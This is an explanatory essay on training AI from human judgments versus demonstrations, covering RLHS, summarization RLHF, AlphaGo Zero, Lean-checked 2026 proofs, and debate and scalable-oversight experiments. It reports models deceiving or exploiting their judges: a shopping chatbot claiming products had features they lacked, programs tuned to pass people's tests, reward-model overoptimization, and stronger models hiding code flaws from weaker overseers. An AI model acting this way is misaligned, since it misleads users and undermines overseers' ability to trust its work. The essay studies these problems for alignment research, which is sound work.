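Judges can also wait to see the consequences before giving a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers who can't see a product's features. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers trained another on ratings given after the judge had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. A chatbot's claims can raise a judge's expectations, but they don't change which features the product has.

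Two hundred people then tried one chatbot or the other. They were about equally satisfied at first, with average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned what they had bought, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. A language model had supplied the training ratings, so people only tested the finished chatbots. Delaying the rating would also suit the gripper. If the clip continued until the arm lifted and moved away, an object that only appeared to be grasped would stay on the table.

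Tools can reveal facts that a judge can't see by reading. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) let language models run code before choosing between a correct and an incorrect program, using problems from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. One model's accuracy rose from 31% to 71% and another's from 38% to 72%. Without the tool, both did worse than chance because they favored the style of the incorrect programs. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study could run code too, and they still accepted many wrong programs. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs someone tries, and RLHF had produced programs that passed the kinds of tests people tend to write.

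An AI assistant can help a person judge or take over the judgment, depending on what it shows. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers, which made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. A side view would give someone judging a grasp this kind of evidence, while a caption stating a 90% chance of success would give them another judge's verdict to trust.

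## Tasks where the machine should surpass its teachers: summaries, Go and mathematics

With more time, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study might have caught many of the mistakes they missed. More time helps less when a machine is meant to do a task better than its teachers, because they may not understand the result well enough to judge it. This problem is small for summaries, which anyone can write, larger for Go, where programs play moves that champions would reject, and largest for proofs that no mathematician had found. People judged the summaries, but the rules of Go determined who won, and a computer program checked the proofs.

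### Summaries that readers preferred to human ones

Many people end a long post on Reddit with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 posts with such summaries and first trained language models to imitate them. They then hired labelers, who made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of the same post. They trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices, using the same formula as for Hopper's clips, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model on this reward.

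The full reward for a summary was

$$R=r-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{imitation}}},$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and the fraction compares how likely the new model and the imitating model are to write that summary. If the new model is 100 times as likely to write it and β is 0.05, the value in the final runs, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23. This keeps the new model close to the kinds of summary that the reward model can score reliably.

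Readers preferred the summaries of a model trained on comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters 43% of the time. For a version of the comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for the greater length of its summaries. Labelers gave the top mark of 7 to 45% of this version's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitating model of the same size.

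The model trained to imitate human summaries came close to matching them, and the model trained on human comparisons surpassed them. But Reddit users wrote those summaries, while paid labelers with detailed instructions and regular feedback judged them, so the result doesn't show that people judge summaries better than they write them. To test that, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the labelers to write summaries for as many hours as they spent comparing them. The researchers say they couldn't collect such a baseline because the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

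Human summaries can also be a poor target. In a collection of news articles with summaries attached, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its summary.

People often disagreed about which summary was better. On one set of pairs, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On another set, taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Training can still work with this much disagreement if the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but some errors are systematic. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the researchers trained a model too hard on an earlier reward model, its summaries got worse,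 and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) makes a general argument for training on comparisons. Annotators differ in skill, so a model that imitates their answers learns from the bad as well as the good, and the best annotators' writing limits how well it can write. Yet the same annotators can choose between two answers that are both better than they would have written, much as people who can't paint can still judge paintings.

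A machine that learns from demonstrations can sometimes surpass its teachers. Abbeel and colleagues' helicopter flew better than its pilot because the pilot's mistakes differed from flight to flight, and a language model that imitates many writers may likewise drop some of their individual errors. The model is also trained on text by better writers than its annotators before it sees any of the annotators' answers. People's ability to compare answers has limits too, since models trained on approval can learn to mislead the people who judge them.

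By 2026, much less depends on how well annotators write. Language models now write many of the example answers that people once wrote, and make many of the comparisons. Where a program can reliably check answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks, developers often reward a model for correct answers and rely less on human demonstrations and comparisons.

### Go without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The first version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. A version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version trained without any expert moves.

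Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a network that looks at a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability *p* for each possible move, and the other is a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, guided by the network, and spends more of them on moves that seem to be working. The share of the search spent on each move is π. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then reduces

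$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a ,$$

along with a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

Suppose the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to win. The first part of the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training to reduce it raises the forecast for similar positions. Suppose the network also gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 60% of its effort on that move. Training to reduce the second part raises that probability. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has better play to imitate, and improving the network makes the next search stronger.

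The researchers trained a second network of the same design on expert games from an online Go server. It started out stronger than the network that learned only from its own games, and it predicted the moves of human professionals better, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero also beat the version that had defeated Lee, by 100 games to 0.

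A high score for predicting human moves is a poor guide to strength when the goal is to play better than people. The comparison was uneven because the imitating network had a fixed collection of games, while the self-play network could keep generating new ones. But that is one of the advantages of automatic scoring, which can judge any number of games. Self-play also avoids the problem that stopped the Atari agents in Montezuma's Revenge, where neither clip was better, because every game of Go has a winner and an opponent of equal strength keeps the result uncertain.

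In Go, judging is easier than playing only if the judge waits until the game ends. Anyone can learn to count a finished board, but judging a single move may take as much skill as finding it. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. If people had trained the program by rating its moves one by one, they could have taught it to avoid that move. In Pong, by contrast, comparisons of short clips were enough to train a program to superhuman scores.

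### Proofs that a program checked

Mathematics has rules for what counts as a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on a confident tone or a neat argument, which can sway a human reader.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A position on an ordinary sphere takes two coordinates, and the conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere, where a position takes four. Michael Freedman had shown in 1982 that certain spaces are the same as this sphere if the match between them only has to be continuous in both directions. A smooth match must meet a stricter condition. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on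 one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions. The reverse function, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so the match isn't smooth there.

For the number line this doesn't matter, because another match (*y* = *x*) is smooth both ways. The conjecture said that a smooth match always exists for four-dimensional spheres too. To refute it, the model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously and then rule out every smooth match. Because there are infinitely many possible matches, mathematicians rule them out all at once by computing an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If the values differ, no smooth match exists.

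The model's results appear in six papers. The lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the proof that was checked in Lean uses a different invariant, based on counting objects called monopoles. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the Khovanov argument follows a program that Morrison helped develop as a research mathematician. That argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense", Morrison jokes. Morrison has started a public project to write a Lean proof of it, and invites mathematicians and other people's AIs to contribute.

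The other major case is the problem 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause, where a clause is something like "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Checking a proposed choice is quick, because it only requires going through the clauses. Finding one by brute force means trying up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices for *n* variables, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed number *c* above zero.

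In October 2026, OpenAI's model found an algorithm that needs at most

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps for a formula with *m* clauses. The notation *O*(…) hides constants. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, this refutes the hypothesis. The exponent is *n* times a factor that shrinks toward zero, so for any *c* it eventually drops below *cn*. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and without the hidden constant, the factor is 0.66 for 2<sup>100</sup> variables and still 0.13 for 2<sup>10,000</sup>.

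The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters because researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their premise.

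People were unable to demonstrate this proof in a narrower sense than they are unable to demonstrate a task for a robot hand. They had the means to write the proof down but lacked the idea. Once a machine had found the argument, people could reproduce it and improve on it. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

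A good judge also didn't guarantee success, because Lean can reject a failed proof but can't supply the missing idea. Earlier that October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the model solved under 10% of the problems it attempted.

### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 5 from some number other than 5 gives 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will misunderstand the theorem.

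This kind of checking can be quick. Szeider published a note on ETH the day after OpenAI's announcement, checking only the formal statement and not the proof. Szeider found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the exponent in the Lean version contains (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*. Both versions refute the hypothesis, but Lean has confirmed only the weaker one.

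The Poincaré result has a similar gap. The formal theorem is exactly the negation of the conjecture, and one exotic sphere is enough to prove it. The companion papers claim much more, including that infinitely many such spheres exist. The Lean proof does not cover those claims, so "checked in Lean" does not apply to all six papers.

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or machines translating a theorem into it incorrectly. He cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary language. Even with such a mismatch, the formal proof establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but the written proof needs a separate check.

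Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding why. Anthropic posted its own refutation of ETH, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. The refutation has a Lean proof as well, but the site hosting the paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a similar experience with a theorem. Yuen had proved a weaker form in 2016 and hoped to return to it. When an AI proof of the stronger form arrived, Yuen presumed it was correct because it reportedly had a Lean formalization, but expected to need time to digest it.

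Fortnow reports that OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its refutation with Ryan Williams. They could not have demonstrated the algorithm before October, but few people are better placed to judge it. Their expertise matters less for checking whether the proof is correct, which Lean does, than for understanding what it means and where else its ideas apply.

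### Whether judging is easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many of the tasks people want machines to do, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The case for judging over demonstrating rests on this assumption. The paper notes an exception for questions answered with just "yes" or "no", where judging the answer takes as much work as answering the question because the judge has nothing else to examine. Asking for an explanation, of which a Lean proof is the extreme case, can make judging easier again, since people usually find it easier to follow a good explanation than to come up with one.

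*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do. People can perform some tasks themselves, so a machine can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform others but can judge the results, which calls for training the machine on their preferences. For a third group, people can judge the results only with help. The paper proposes to provide that help through a debate in which two machines argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one is right.

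They compare these groups to classes of problem in the theory of computation. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean finding a solution is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one.

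Factoring makes the belief plausible. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a similar example with two 1,000-digit primes, where checking their product takes a split second but finding the primes from it is practically impossible.

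Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists reasons to believe they do, including the many failed attempts to solve 3-SAT and similar problems quickly. That reason looks weaker now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which had also withstood years of attempts, has been disproved. A better reason is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The new algorithm narrows the known gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution, but it is still far slower than polynomial time. It also provides no faster way to solve other hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of many cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

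Debate would reach beyond NP. Suppose a machine claims that White can force a win from some chess position. A full justification must cover every reply by Black, White's answer to each, and so on, and no person could read it all. In a debate, the opposing machine picks the one reply it expects to refute the claim. The first machine answers, and they continue until the judge has only the final position to check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

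"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test of debate using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two programs, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Because the judge was a network and the debaters could only point at real pixels, the experiment tests the structure of a debate but not how people respond to misleading arguments.

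### The case against the general claim

Critics object that the analogy with P and NP is circular. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so someone who studies mainly such problems will come to expect checking to be easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, because the writer can choose a simple case, such as a program that prints one word and ends. But no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

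Defenders reply that a judge need not be able to judge every case. If someone asks for a pile of sand at least six inches high and the result is very close to six inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Likewise, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that is hard to predict and ask for a clearer one. Judges can then rely on the cases they understand, though they will turn down some good work.

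This reply is weaker when the maker is searching for the judge's mistakes, as reinforcement learning in effect does. Work that exploits those mistakes doesn't have to look like a borderline case, as the example of the gripper in front of the camera shows.

Another difficulty is that people can judge some of the qualities they care about much more easily than others. A shopper can see a refrigerator's size and price, but can't tell in the shop whether it will be noisy at night or awkward to clean. Someone buying software can try its buttons but may not be able to tell whether it has security holes. Paying for the qualities that are easy to judge, or training a machine on them, doesn't ensure the others. Some of the defenders accept this and claim only that where checking work is easier than doing it, a machine's work is safer to use.

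The theoretical paper *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that some intractable problems become tractable with a verifier that can check whether an unfinished text can still be completed in a way that meets the requirements. Suppose a program must guess a secret string of 20 zeros and ones. If it can check only complete guesses, it may need 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, checks. If it can check after each digit whether the string so far is correct, 20 checks are enough.

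Judging unfinished work, however, can be as hard as doing the whole task. To tell whether a partial assignment of values can still satisfy a 3-SAT formula, the verifier has to solve the rest of the formula. Judging a Go position halfway through a game is also hard, although counting a finished board is easy. The claim that judging is easier than doing is therefore most reliable for finished work whose important qualities are all visible, and least reliable for single steps and hidden qualities.

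### Help for human judges

Recent experiments on assisted judging give mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which they already held strong views. Some talked to one AI adviser, and others to two advisers that argued opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, accuracy improved by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for people who began with skeptical beliefs.

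Reliable sources already existed for these claims, so the researchers knew the right answers. That makes the test meaningful, but also easier than the situation debate is meant for, in which the advisers know far more than anyone who could grade them.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in several games, and rated the models by the Elo system used in chess, where a gap of 400 points normally means that the stronger player wins about ten games in 11. They estimated that at that gap, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia and 10.0% when the stronger model tries to hide a flaw in computer code. Success fell further as the stronger model improved. The overseers were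 models, so people might do better or worse, but the differences between games suggest that a method that helps in one setting may offer little protection in another.

The help available to mathematicians has improved much faster. In June 2026, Computational Complexity (2026) advised readers not to attack P versus NP through Lean and complained that no AI would produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about the class P. Four months later, OpenAI had a Lean proof of its 3-SAT algorithm, including limits on the algorithm's running time and memory.

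Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how much labor such help saves. By an old rule of thumb, translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal proof takes 40 hours. If a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's verification took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time on many computers, so they are not directly comparable to hours of human labor. Even if Cook's estimate were ten times too high, no team would have done that much work for a single paper.

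A machine can also help people judge a proof by making it easier to read. Gasarch found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, even for experts, and reports that Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite one, a proof of the unique games conjecture, and got a better version. Unlike a Lean proof, which removes the need to judge each step, an expository rewrite makes it easier for a person to judge the ideas.

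Formal checking is hard to extend to the other tasks in which machines might surpass people. Someone who orders an app could in principle demand a formal proof that it does what they want and has no security holes. But stating those requirements precisely might take as much work as writing the app, and they would have to know exactly what they wanted. Mathematicians had spent decades making the Poincaré conjecture precise before a machine was used to try to refute it, and nobody has defined a good summary that precisely.
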